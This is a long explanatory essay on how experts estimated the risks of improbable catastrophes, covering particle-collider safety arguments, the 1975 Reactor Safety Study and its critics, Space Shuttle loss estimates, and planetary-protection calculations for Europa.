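"Probing the Improbable" uses Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth as its example of a failed theory. Kelvin calculated from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, when it is about 4.5 billion. He didn't know about radioactivity, which keeps the Earth warm. The paper's example of a failed model is the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test of 1954. The Los Alamos designers expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had neglected lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one fisherman died. The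 same laboratory had produced LA-602, the report on whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and everyone knew that the stakes of the Castle Bravo test were high.

There are no good statistics on errors in risk assessments, so Ord and colleagues use evidence from other fields:

- In a large database of biomedical papers, journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000. Researchers estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.
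- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time when they give drugs, although patients' lives may depend on it.
- A sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, mostly from rounding and copying.

From this evidence, they consider a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in a simple calculation reasonable. The evidence applies only loosely to colliders. Physicists checking whether an experiment could destroy the Earth presumably take more care than the average author, and many errors don't change a paper's conclusion. On the other hand, many seriously flawed papers are never retracted. The collider debate also had its own errors. For example, until 2015, Kent's paper misstated the most cautious bound from Busza's team by a factor of two.

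The supernova argument has about 30 steps. Ord and colleagues calculate that if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed, which they say would easily overshadow the bound of 2 × 10^-9 per year. This comparison is a little hasty, because the argument could be flawed without a catastrophe following. At 0.3%, the second term in their formula exceeds the bound only if the annual chance of disaster, given a flaw, is above about 7 in 10 million. A physicist who trusts the separate theoretical case against strangelets might put that chance lower.

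In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in its safety case. Our planet's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because even if natural collisions often destroyed planets, anyone considering the question would be living on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this effect with a model of when planets form, and concluded that the risk from accelerators was below 10^-12 per year. Ord and colleagues rightly present this as proof that experts can miss an important flaw. But the safety argument's conclusion still held after the flaw was corrected, which is a reason to think that P(X|not A) may be small.

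### Three arguments about black holes

By 2008, attention had moved to CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which would collide protons at higher energies than any earlier machine. Under some theories, it could create microscopic black holes. Physicists expected these to evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which nobody had observed, and critics asked what would happen if the black holes didn't evaporate.

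Giddings and Mangano answered in a safety analysis that Ord and colleagues praise for its structure. It gives no probability of disaster and rests on three arguments, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail:

- **Black holes decay.** Several different physical theories imply that a microscopic black hole would disappear almost immediately.
- **Stable black holes would keep their charge.** Cosmic rays must also create black holes if the LHC can. Those with an electric charge would come to a stop inside the Earth, and the Earth is still here. Stable black holes from the collider could be dangerous only if they quickly lost their charge, which is hard to reconcile with current physics.
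- **Dense stars have survived.** Even a stable, neutral black hole would in some theories grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first. In the theories where it would grow fast, black holes made by cosmic rays would also quickly consume white dwarfs and neutron stars, and astronomers observe such stars at great ages.

Several arguments leave less doubt than one, provided they don't fail together. If each of these three had a 1% chance of being wrong and the failures were independent, the chance that all were wrong would be one in a million. But an error in our understanding of black holes could undermine both the argument about decay and the argument about charge. If the argument about charge were wrong in half the cases where the argument about decay was wrong, and the argument from dense stars still failed independently, the chance that all three were wrong would be 1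 in 20,000, which is 50 times as high. The argument from dense stars is valuable mainly because it rests largely on astronomical observations.

Ord and colleagues still thought that the LHC's safety report should not settle the question. They asked what a person would have to believe to accept the risk. With 6.5 billion people alive and a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the chance that the safety argument is flawed, P(not A), multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is flawed, P(X|not A), has to be below 1.5 × 10^-7. If the argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, which is a generous assumption, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. With a limit of ten expected deaths, closer to what Kent thought people would accept, it has to be below about 1 in 65,000. Ord and colleagues said that nobody really knows what this chance is, and that it would be overly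 bold to assume such a low value without a substantive argument.

This reasoning shows that the case for the LHC's safety depended on a number that nobody had tried to justify. It cannot show that the LHC was dangerous, and they did not claim that it was. A physicist might reply that the number is obviously tiny, because a flaw in a safety report does not make black holes any more likely to consume the Earth. That may well be right, but it is another argument that could contain a mistake. CERN went ahead, and the collider has since run for years without disaster. That record rules out only a fairly high annual risk, and even this inference is subject to the problem that Tegmark and Bostrom identified.

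For future assessments, Ord and colleagues recommend that separate groups repeat the calculations, that researchers look for independent theories and models that give the same answer, and that one team make the assessment while another tries to find fault with it. Kent wanted the limit on acceptable risk to be agreed before anyone proposes an experiment, and wanted people with no stake in the experiment to join the debate.

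## Reactor accidents and the Space Shuttle: estimates that experience could test

If physicists had badly underestimated the risk from a collider, there might have been nobody left to correct them. Engineers who estimated the risks of nuclear reactors and the Space Shuttle could learn from experience, because a reactor core can melt or a shuttle can break up without ending the world, and both later happened.

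In 1957, Brookhaven National Laboratory calculated that a worst-case reactor accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which then regulated American reactors, asked experts how likely such an accident was. The AEC settled on about 1 in a million per reactor per year, the first official probability for a reactor disaster, and admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure.

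In 1972 the AEC commissioned a proper calculation. According to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) history, some AEC officials hoped to prove that reactors were safe by comparing meltdowns with other catastrophes. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed about 60 people for three years. In 1975 the NRC took over from the AEC as regulator, and later that year it published the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

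### Event trees and fault trees

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split uranium atoms are radioactive. If every cooling system fails, the water boils away and the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team had to find the ways this could happen and estimate how likely each was.

Rasmussen's team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches forwards. At each branch a safety system either works or fails, so each path through the tree is a possible accident. A fault tree starts with the failure of one system and works backwards to the smaller faults that could cause it. The analyst adds the probabilities of two faults if either would be enough to cause the failure, and multiplies them if both are necessary. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) credit Rasmussen's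 team with the first large-scale use of both methods. They think the methods fit AI poorly because nobody can list in advance the ways it might fail.

One of the accidents the team analysed begins with a power cut at a pressurised water reactor, the commoner of the two American types:

1. The plant loses its electricity supply from the grid. Operating records suggested that this happened about 0.2 times a year.
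2. The auxiliary feedwater system, which should then carry away the heat, also fails. A fault tree gave this a probability of 1.5 × 10^-4.
3. Nobody restores the grid supply within about an hour, which would be soon enough to use the plant's normal cooling equipment. Records gave this a probability of 0.2.

The product is 6 × 10^-6 per year, or about 1 in 170,000. The second number depends on the first. With grid power available, the feedwater system would fail only 4 × 10^-5 of the time. During a power cut, however, its electric pumps need the plant's emergency diesel generators, and the two reactors at this site shared one of them. An analyst who overlooked this dependence would have got 1.6 × 10^-6, nearly four times too low.

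A core melt doesn't necessarily release much radioactivity. In about half of these cases, the team expected power to return in time to run the sprays and other equipment that trap radioactive material inside the containment building. If that equipment didn't run, they estimated a 60% chance that high pressure would rupture the building. They therefore put the probability of a large release by this route at about 2 × 10^-6 per year.

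### Data and judgement

Reactors had run for only a few hundred reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), too few to provide most of the failure rates the team needed. The team therefore used data on pumps, valves and other parts from coal-fired power stations and chemical plants, where conditions were often similar. Specialists then raised the rates for parts that would have to work in radiation and hot steam during an accident.

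Most of the resulting rates had uncertainty ranges spanning a factor of 10 or 100, and a few spanned a factor of 1,000. The team treated the rates as lognormal and combined them by Monte Carlo simulation.

Earlier fault trees had often given system failure probabilities of 10^-8 or lower, which contradicted ordinary experience. Rasmussen's team got much higher numbers, mostly between 10^-4 and 10^-1 for the pressurised water reactor, partly because they included human error. They estimated that in some circumstances an operator would fail to open a manual valve 1 time in 100, while a fault in the valve itself would keep it closed only 1 time in 10,000. Maintenance also mattered, because equipment that is out of service for one hour a week is unavailable 0.6% of the time, however well made it is.

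Some events had almost no recorded cases. The team put the chance that a reactor's main pressure vessel would burst at 10^-7 per year, which was low enough to ignore because it would have had to be at least 100 times higher to affect the total.

### One core melt in 20,000 years, and the meteorites

The team added up the frequencies of the accidents and got a core-melt frequency of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. With the 100 reactors expected by 1980, that meant a 1 in 200 chance of a melt each year somewhere in the United States. The team expected most melts to kill nobody outside the plant, since many deaths would also require a large release, unfavourable weather and a dense population downwind.

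The report's executive summary set these figures beside other disasters.

| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Hurricane | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
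| Accident at any of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The comparison with meteorites is misleading. The frequencies for reactors and meteorites came from calculations, whereas many of the others came from historical records. The reactor row also includes only deaths soon after the accident, because the team had no comparable data on delayed deaths from other disasters.

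The same summary also includes an accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor-year that would cause 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That would be about 5,000 cancers over 30 years, and with 100 reactors the chance of such an accident is 1 in 10,000 per year. If potentially fatal cancers are counted along with early deaths, the estimated chance of a disaster on this scale is therefore about 100 times that of the lethal meteorite.

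The team declined to judge whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC was less careful, saying in its press release that the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks. Its chairman called the report "soundly based and impressive".

### What the Lewis committee found

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, had misgivings about the report, especially its summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed a review group that included past critics and defenders of the report, chaired by Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group published its findings in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

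The group couldn't tell whether the estimated core-melt frequency was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had probably overstated the risk by giving operators little credit for improvising during an accident, and had probably understated it by treating common causes of failure inadequately and missing some accidents altogether. The group also doubted that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as the team claimed. It couldn't weigh these errors against one another, but it was certain that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five either way, was too small, though it declined to offer a replacement.

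Their most striking example concerns control rods, which stop the chain reaction. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail in a boiling water reactor, the other American type. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail with a probability of 10^-12. If instead one failure in 100 came from a cause that disabled all three, the probability would be 10^-6. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took their geometric mean, the square root of their product:

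√(10^-12 × 10^-6) = 10^-9.

Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this procedure "boggles the mind". The lower bound was absurdly low, and no evidence showed that the true value lay midway between the bounds on a logarithmic scale. The ordinary average of the same bounds is 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times the team's figure. The choice of average therefore changed the figure by far more than the factor of five that the team allowed for all its uncertainty. This figure had little influence on the overall result, but the reviewers found other weak statistics in the report.

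They also objected that the team had studied two reactors in detail and applied the results to 98 others. One of the two had an automatic pump trip that reduced the calculated chance of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors did not have one.

The team reported medians, and Lewis and colleagues noted that some readers had mistaken them for means. If the factor of five marks a 90% range and the distribution is lognormal, a median of 1 in 20,000 corresponds to a mean of about 1 in 12,000. If the range should have been a factor of 30 either way, the same median would correspond to a mean of about 1 in 2,400, five times higher.

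AEC regulatory staff who reviewed the study's 1974 draft believed that its accident probabilities were generally too high, according to a document now held by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Science Applications, Inc., a contractor that had helped quantify the study's fault trees, defended the results in its reply to the Lewis group, *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*. It argued that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high, but it agreed with Lewis that the uncertainty was understated, putting the error bars at 13 times too small.

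### The regulator's response

In a January policy statement, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff not to use the study's probabilities as the main basis for any regulatory decision. Anyone comparing reactors with other hazards had to mention the wide uncertainty and how hard it was to trust probabilities far too low for experience to confirm.

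The NRC still supported wider use of the method, as the Lewis group had recommended. Staff could use it to compare designs or rank accidents by importance where the data were good enough. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, questioned whether anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than the limit set by experience, as a claim of safety would require.

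### Three accidents, or five reactors

Ten weeks after the policy statement, part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The previous autumn, the Lewis group had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in 300 reactor-years is 1.5%.

A single early accident could be bad luck, so the whole record is a better test. A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in 1986, and three reactors melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. According to International Atomic Energy Agency records, the world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, including about 5,000 in the United States. The last column below gives the chance of seeing at least as many events if the estimate of 1 in 20,000 were correct and the events were independent.

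| What is counted | Events | Observed frequency per reactor-year | Chance if the estimate was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| US accidents | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 22% |
| Accidents worldwide | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Damaged reactors worldwide | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |

Accidents have been more frequent than the estimate implied, but three accidents are too few to refute it. The underlying frequency could plausibly be anywhere between about 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 2,300. The estimate looks much worse if each damaged reactor is counted separately, but one tsunami disabled the cooling at all three Fukushima reactors, so treating them as independent repeats the mistake that fault-tree analysts try to avoid.

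The accident record is stronger evidence against the Science Applications estimate. If the rate of core melts had been one-twelfth of the study's mean, the chance of three or more accidents in 20,000 reactor-years would have been about 1 in 2,700.

Differences in design make any such comparison doubtful. Rasmussen's team studied American water-cooled reactors of the early 1970s. Chernobyl's reactor used graphite to sustain the chain reaction, which could speed up as the cooling water boiled, and it had no American-style containment building. Excluding Chernobyl leaves two of the three accidents. If about four-fifths of the world's reactor-years came from reactors similar to the American ones, the chance of those two accidents under the original estimate is roughly 20%. The Fukushima reactors were of an American boiling-water design, but no American plant had the same exposure to tsunamis.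 Reactors also changed after each accident, so the average accident rate over 50 years isn't the rate for any particular plant today.

These totals also depend on which accidents are counted. They leave out partial melts at the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, because those reactors were quite different types. They include Three Mile Island, where the damage stayed mostly inside the reactor vessel. Rasmussen's team had no category for a partial melt and would have counted the accident as a complete melt.

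### The Shuttle: 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000

There have been far fewer Space Shuttle flights than years of reactor operation, but shuttles failed often enough to settle a much larger disagreement between estimates. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the presidential commission that investigated the loss of *Challenger*, which broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from NASA's managers. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

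A range safety officer, responsible for protecting the public from stray rockets, had examined nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found 121 failures, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that a failure rate of 1 in 50 might be fair for mature designs, that great care might bring it below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 was probably out of reach. NASA officials argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They were treating the need for a reliable Shuttle as evidence that it was reliable.

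Estimates for the main engines varied in the same way. Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre put the chance of failure at 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000 and NASA management at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Managers had also misread warnings from earlier flights. Hot gas had eroded the rubber rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets, in one case through a third of a ring's radius. NASA concluded from this that the rings had a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the designers had not understood the joint.

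*Challenger* was lost on the 25th flight. The chance of losing a shuttle by then was 1 in 4,000 under the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight, and 22% under the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100. *Columbia* broke up on its return from orbit in 2003, and the programme ended in 2011 with two losses in 135 flights. The chance of two or more losses in that many flights was 39% under the engineers' estimate and about 1 in a million under the managers'. Based on the flight record, the average risk per flight was between 1 in 560 and 1 in 19. That range is too wide to show that the engineers' estimate was accurate, but the managers' estimate falls far outside it.

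Even the engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights. NASA's retrospective analysis, *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2011), put the risk on those flights at about 1 in 10, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end of the programme. If that is right, the chance of 24 successes before *Challenger* was only 8%. A run of successes that short is poor evidence of safety. But the retrospective is also a calculated estimate, made after the faults that destroyed two shuttles were known, so it is not an independent check on the engineers' estimates.

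### Using the estimates to choose repairs

Rasmussen's team was more useful when it compared accidents with one another. It found that in one reactor, only two valves in a row kept water at very high pressure out of pipes built for about a quarter of that pressure. Operators could not tell if one valve had failed open, and the second could then fail and start an accident that bypassed the containment building. The team estimated the probability of this accident at 4 × 10^-6 per year, which made it the main source of large releases from that type of reactor. Testing the valves separately each month would cut the probability by a factor of about 20. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues reported that the problem had been dealt with at the affected reactors.

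Nobody needed to trust the figure of 4 × 10^-6 to make that repair. Even if the true probability had been ten times lower, a monthly test was an easy way to remove most of it.

The NRC was slower to act on another of the rankings. In the team's calculations for the pressurised water reactor, small leaks caused about seven times as many core melts as the largest pipe breaks, and human error contributed heavily. Lewis and colleagues complained in September 1978 that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect the importance of small leaks and human error. At Three Mile Island in March 1979, a relief valve stuck open, which had the same effect as a small leak, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water.

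A ranking of accidents also leaves out any that analysts did not list. When the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reassessed five plants in 1990, it described failures that analysts had recognised less well in 1975, including leaking seals on the main coolant pumps, and advised caution about any core-damage frequency below 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. At Fukushima, the plant lost grid power, then its emergency generators, and nobody restored power in time. Rasmussen's team had listed and analysed much the same sequence, but it had based its probability of restoring power on ordinary grid failures. At Fukushima an earthquake cut the grid supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded the generators and wrecked much of the equipment that workers needed to reconnect the power.

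## Microbes carried to other worlds: a formula that a review panel rejected

Engineers eventually saw enough accidents to check their estimates for reactors and the Space Shuttle, but a space agency may never find out whether one of its probes left living microbes on another world. Jupiter's moon Europa probably has a salty ocean beneath its ice, and a hardy bacterium from Earth might be able to grow there. If the ocean surrounds the whole moon, the bacterium's descendants could spread throughout it, and nobody could remove them. Scientists who later found life there might not know whether it was native, and any native life might not survive the competition.

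The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to avoid the "harmful contamination" of other worlds but gives no numerical limit. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, sets limits in its voluntary guidelines.

### The formula and the limit of 1 in 10,000

In 1965 the astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman estimated the risk to Mars by multiplying the number of microbes on a spacecraft by the probability of each step towards contamination. The National Academies' *Policies and Practices in Planetary Protection*, a history of the rules, describes a later version of the Coleman-Sagan formula with six terms:

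P(contamination) = N × R × P(survival) × P(impact) × P(release) × P(growth).

N is the number of microbes aboard, and R is the fraction left after sterilisation. The other terms are the probabilities that a microbe survives the journey, that the craft hits the surface, that the microbe gets out of the craft and that it then grows. Strictly, the product is the expected number of microbes that grow there. When that number is far below one, it is almost the same as the probability that at least one does.

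The probability of growth was the hardest term to estimate. Between 1964 and 1978, scientists' values for Mars differed by a factor of up to ten billion, so the same spacecraft could need drastic sterilisation or none at all, depending on which value was used.

The limit has a simpler origin. In 1964 COSPAR accepted a probability below 1 in 10,000 that a planetary lander would carry even one living organism. In 1969 it limited the probability of contaminating a planet to 1 in 1,000 over the whole period when scientists would be searching it for life, and divided this allowance among the spacefaring nations. Sagan and Coleman had imagined 60 landers and 30 other missions to Mars. If those 90 missions shared the 1969 allowance equally, each would get about 1 in 90,000.

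In 2000, a task group of the US National Research Council proposed a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that each mission to Europa would contaminate its ocean. The National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa* gave COSPAR's earlier use of the number as the reason. In 1964, however, the number had applied to the chance that a craft carried a living organism. The task group's own example began with about 150 billion living microbes aboard, so it would have failed the 1964 test. The limit was therefore a policy choice based on precedent and was not derived from the value of an uncontaminated ocean.

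### How the Europa example passed

In the National Academies appendix *Calculating the Probability of Contamination, Pc*, the task group showed how NASA might check a mission against the limit. The group sorted microbes into four types by resistance to radiation and multiplied each population by seven factors. Almost all the risk came from rare microbes such as *Deinococcus radiodurans*, which can survive very high doses. The table shows the calculation for that type, starting with the 150,000 that would grow in a laboratory dish.

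| Factor | Value | Microbes remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Living cells for each one that grows in a dish | 1,000 | 150 million |
| 2. Fraction left after sterilising the whole craft (none assumed) | 1 | 150 million |
| 3. Fraction that survives the cruise through space | 0.5 | 75 million |
| 4. Fraction that survives radiation near Europa | 10^-5 | 750 |
| 5. Probability of landing at a geologically active site | 0.1 | 75 |
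| 6. Fraction buried under at least a metre of ice | 0.5 | 37.5 |
| 7. Probability of surviving and multiplying in the ocean | 10^-6 | 3.8 × 10^-5 |

The other three types add less than 1% to the total, which passes the limit by a factor of 2.7.

The fourth factor assumes that every part of the craft receives a dose of 7 megarads. Manufacturers commonly sterilise medical products with 2.5. At 6 megarads, a hundred times as many of the hardiest microbes survive as at 7, and the result is 3.8 × 10^-3, almost 40 times the limit. At 8 megarads, the result is about 1.3 × 10^-7, nearly 30,000 times smaller than at 6.

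The task group admitted that the seventh factor was a guess. It was the product of a 20% chance of surviving conditions on the way to and in the ocean, a 50% chance of finding the right nutrients, a 1 in 1,000 chance of being able to use the available energy, and a 1 in 100 chance of being suited to growth in the cold or under the high pressure, which comes to 1 in a million. A minority of the group thought the chance of growth was "indistinguishable from zero", because no place on Earth combines all of Europa's extremes. If they were right, the product of all the formula's factors is practically zero. If the seventh factor were instead 3 in a million, the example would fail.

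The group offered the calculation only as an illustration. It chose plausible, cautious inputs, did not account for uncertainty, and assumed that all the factors were independent. Even so, COSPAR later adopted a simplified version as official policy. ESA's *Planetary Protection for JEO and JGO* (2010), a set of mission planners' slides on two proposed orbiters of Jupiter's moons, presents the seven factors as an example.

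### The 2012 panel's objections

In 2012 a new National Research Council panel advised space agencies to stop multiplying estimated factors to calculate the probability of contamination. It would allow the method only if data "unequivocally define the values, statistical variation, and mutual independence of every factor", a standard that Rasmussen's reactor study could not have met either.

The panel thought that, with the possible exception of the landing site, nobody could confidently estimate any of the factors even to within orders of magnitude. Even the number of microbes aboard was uncertain, because NASA's standard test counts only spores that survive heating and then grow in a dish, and fewer than 1% of the kinds of microbe in nature have ever grown in a laboratory. The panel thought this number could be off by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which would put an error at least that large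 into the result, far more than the margin of 2.7.

Some of the task group's inputs were cautious, but not all. It gave the craft a 1 in 10 chance of landing at an active site, although models of Europa's surface suggested about 1 in 1,000. The lower figure would have cut the result to 3.8 × 10^-7. But the group had no data on how many of the microbes were highly resistant to radiation, so it arbitrarily assumed 0.1%. If the true share were 0.3%, the example would fail.

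The panel also objected that several factors overlapped. Microbes that withstand vacuum and radiation during the cruise are probably the ones that withstand radiation near Europa, and burial in ice affects how much radiation they receive. How far this changes the result depends on which factors overlap:

- **Cruise and radiation.** If every microbe able to survive the radiation also survived the cruise, the third factor would rise from 0.5 to 1. The result would double to 7.5 × 10^-5, which still passes.
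- **Radiation and survival in the ocean.** If the microbes tough enough to get through the radiation also survived every later environment, the 20% within the seventh factor would become 100%. The result would be 1.9 × 10^-4, which fails.
- **Burial and radiation.** If ice shielded the buried microbes so that they received 6 megarads, not 7, the result would again be 3.8 × 10^-3.

The panel also objected that all the microbes on a spacecraft share one landing site, whereas the formula treats each as if it reached an active area independently. This is an error, but it cannot make the result too low. Suppose that growth in the ocean were certain. The formula would give 37.5 successful microbes, which looks like certain contamination, but the probability would be only 10%, because nine craft in ten would land somewhere inactive and deliver none, while the tenth would deliver about 375. When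 the expected number is as small as 3.8 × 10^-5, the shared site makes almost no difference.

Another weakness of COSPAR's version was that it let missions add more factors, as the Juno mission to Jupiter had done. Every added factor below 1 lowers the result, even if an earlier factor already covers the same effect.

Some earlier studies had avoided estimating growth by assuming that any microbe that arrived would multiply. The panel rejected this too. Most microbes have specific needs that few environments meet, and no evidence suggests that all of them can grow anywhere. An agency that assumed they could might require sterilisation that engineers could not achieve, or have to cancel a mission needlessly.

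### Seven yes-or-no questions

The panel proposed replacing the formula with seven questions. The first four concern whether the destination lacks something Earth life needs: liquid water, essential chemical elements, tolerable physical conditions or a source of chemical energy. The fifth is whether the craft has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of contacting a habitable environment within 1,000 years. The sixth is whether a lack of complex nutrients would stop damaged microbes from recovering, and the seventh is whether moderate heating would kill every type of microbe that could grow at the destination.

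If the answer to any of the first six questions is yes, the mission is exempt from strict precautions. If only the seventh answer is yes, engineers must heat the sealed components. If all seven answers are no, engineers must use stringent measures such as sterilising the finished craft, or the agency must cancel the mission.

Several mediocre barriers could together satisfy the formula easily, since six independent factors of 1 in 10 multiply to one in a million. Under the panel's rule, a mission passes only if at least one barrier is good enough by itself, so dependence between barriers no longer matters.

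The fifth question still requires a judgement of probability, because it contains the old limit of 1 in 10,000. To answer it for a craft meant only to fly past a moon, someone has to multiply the chance of a crash by the chance that the wreckage then reaches water, which is the kind of calculation the panel wanted to avoid.

The other questions use the phrase "do current data indicate", by which the panel meant a scientific consensus about how reliable the available information is. The panel did not say how sure the scientists had to be. If they are 99% sure that a moon lacks an energy source, they may answer yes, but the remaining 1% chance that it has one is a hundred times the old limit. The mission is then safe enough only if other barriers would probably stop the microbes, and the rule doesn't require checking those barriers after a yes.

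A yes-or-no rule can also magnify a small disagreement. In 2000 the minority put the chance of growth on Europa at effectively zero, and the majority at one in a million. The example mission passed with either estimate. Under a yes-or-no rule, the minority would presumably have said that conditions on Europa rule out growth, and the majority would have disagreed. That one answer could decide whether engineers had to sterilise the craft.

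COSPAR replaced its numerical policy with mission categories in 1984, and Mars landers later had to meet fixed standards of cleanliness. The National Academies pointed out that a fixed standard still implicitly assumes some probability of growth. Landers that search for life are allowed about 30 spores on their surfaces. If every spore reached the soil alive, keeping the risk of contamination below 1 in 10,000 would require each spore's probability of growing to be below about 3 in a million. Other landers are allowed 300,000 spores, so the probability would have to be below about 3 in 10 billion.

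### What NASA did with Europa Clipper

Sometimes an agency can avoid the calculation. When the Galileo probe neared the end of its mission at Jupiter, NASA decided to crash it into the planet, as SpaceRef's *Galileo Spacecraft to be crashed into Jupiter to Safeguard Europa and Io* reported. NASA could not rely on this for Europa Clipper, launched in 2024 to make more than 40 close passes of Europa, because the craft might fail partway and hit the moon.

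Clipper's engineers went back to multiplying probabilities, with a limit of 1 in 10,000. In *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary*, McCoy, DiNicola and colleagues (2021) present their model as exact and "interdependent". It multiplies the chance of an impact, the chance of resurfacing given an impact, and the chance that microbes survive given both. Resurfacing is geological activity that might carry material down from the surface, and the engineers cautiously assumed that any such activity would bring microbes to water. The results as of December 2020 were as follows.

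| | Best case | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 4.2 × 10^-3 | 1.3 × 10^-2 | 2.4 × 10^-2 |
| Resurfacing, given impact | 6.6 × 10^-5 | 2.7 × 10^-3 | 3.5 × 10^-2 |
| Survival, given both | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Contamination | 1.9 × 10^-7 | 2.3 × 10^-5 | 8.2 × 10^-4 |

This model addresses several of the panel's objections. Its probabilities are conditional, and it follows the debris of one craft to one part of the moon. It also hardly depends on biology, since the best estimate would rise only to 3.3 × 10^-5 if every microbe survived. The estimate depends mostly on geology and the path of the spacecraft, and the panel had suggested basing it on where and how a craft hits the surface.

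The result still depends on the period chosen. The task group of 2000 wanted to protect Europa's ocean for ever, but Clipper's calculation stops in the year 3000. If Europa's surface is on average 20 million years old, the chance that a given square kilometre is resurfaced within 1,000 years is about 1 in 20,000, but over a long enough period it is almost certain. Smith and Hendrickson (2022), in *Protecting ocean worlds*, explain that 100 years seemed too short for exploring the outer planets and that nobody had a solid justification for 10,000. Over 10,000 years, Clipper's best estimate would be roughly ten times higher, too high to pass, unless the extra centuries of radiation killed the microbes first.

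An earlier version of the model gave 1.5 × 10^-4, which was above the limit. In November 2018 outside experts reviewed the inputs with the project team. They accepted the model but recommended making some of its assumptions less cautious. According to Smith and Hendrickson, three changes were enough to bring the result below the limit. The team assumed that each fragment of a crashed craft would contaminate one square of the surface instead of four, changed the impact angle at which debris would ricochet, and lowered the radiation dose that counts as sterilising from 10 megarads to 2.5.

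Changing inputs after a failed test looks suspicious, and the new sterilising dose is hard to reconcile with the figures from 2000, in which 10% of the hardiest microbes survived 4 megarads. Smith and Hendrickson concede that the data did not allow accurate extrapolation for such organisms. But the final best estimate stays below the limit even if radiation kills nothing, so that result does not depend on the new dose. The assumptions about debris matter more, and they will stay uncertain until someone measures the mechanical properties of Europa's ice.

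NASA accepted the best estimate as showing compliance, although the worst case is eight times the limit. If one of these two estimates is right, the mean risk is above the limit when the worst case has more than about a 10% chance of being the right one. That would be high for a case that combines several pessimistic inputs, but not by a large margin.

### COSPAR's current policy and samples from Mars

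COSPAR's current policy, COSPAR (2026), also still uses probabilities, combined with a flow diagram for icy worlds, which are nearly round bodies with an outer layer made mostly of water ice. Missions to these worlds fall into a stricter category by default, and a team that wants a lighter one has to justify it. The policy sets the lower limit for the growth of Earth life at -28°C, with some margin, and protects icy worlds for 1,000 years.

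The temperature limit works well as a yes-or-no test because scientists can compare it with measurements and no known Earth organism multiplies below it. The lighter category is vaguer, requiring a "remote" chance of contamination. COSPAR defines this as meaning either that there are no places where Earth organisms could survive and multiply, or that there is a "very low likelihood" of the organisms reaching them.

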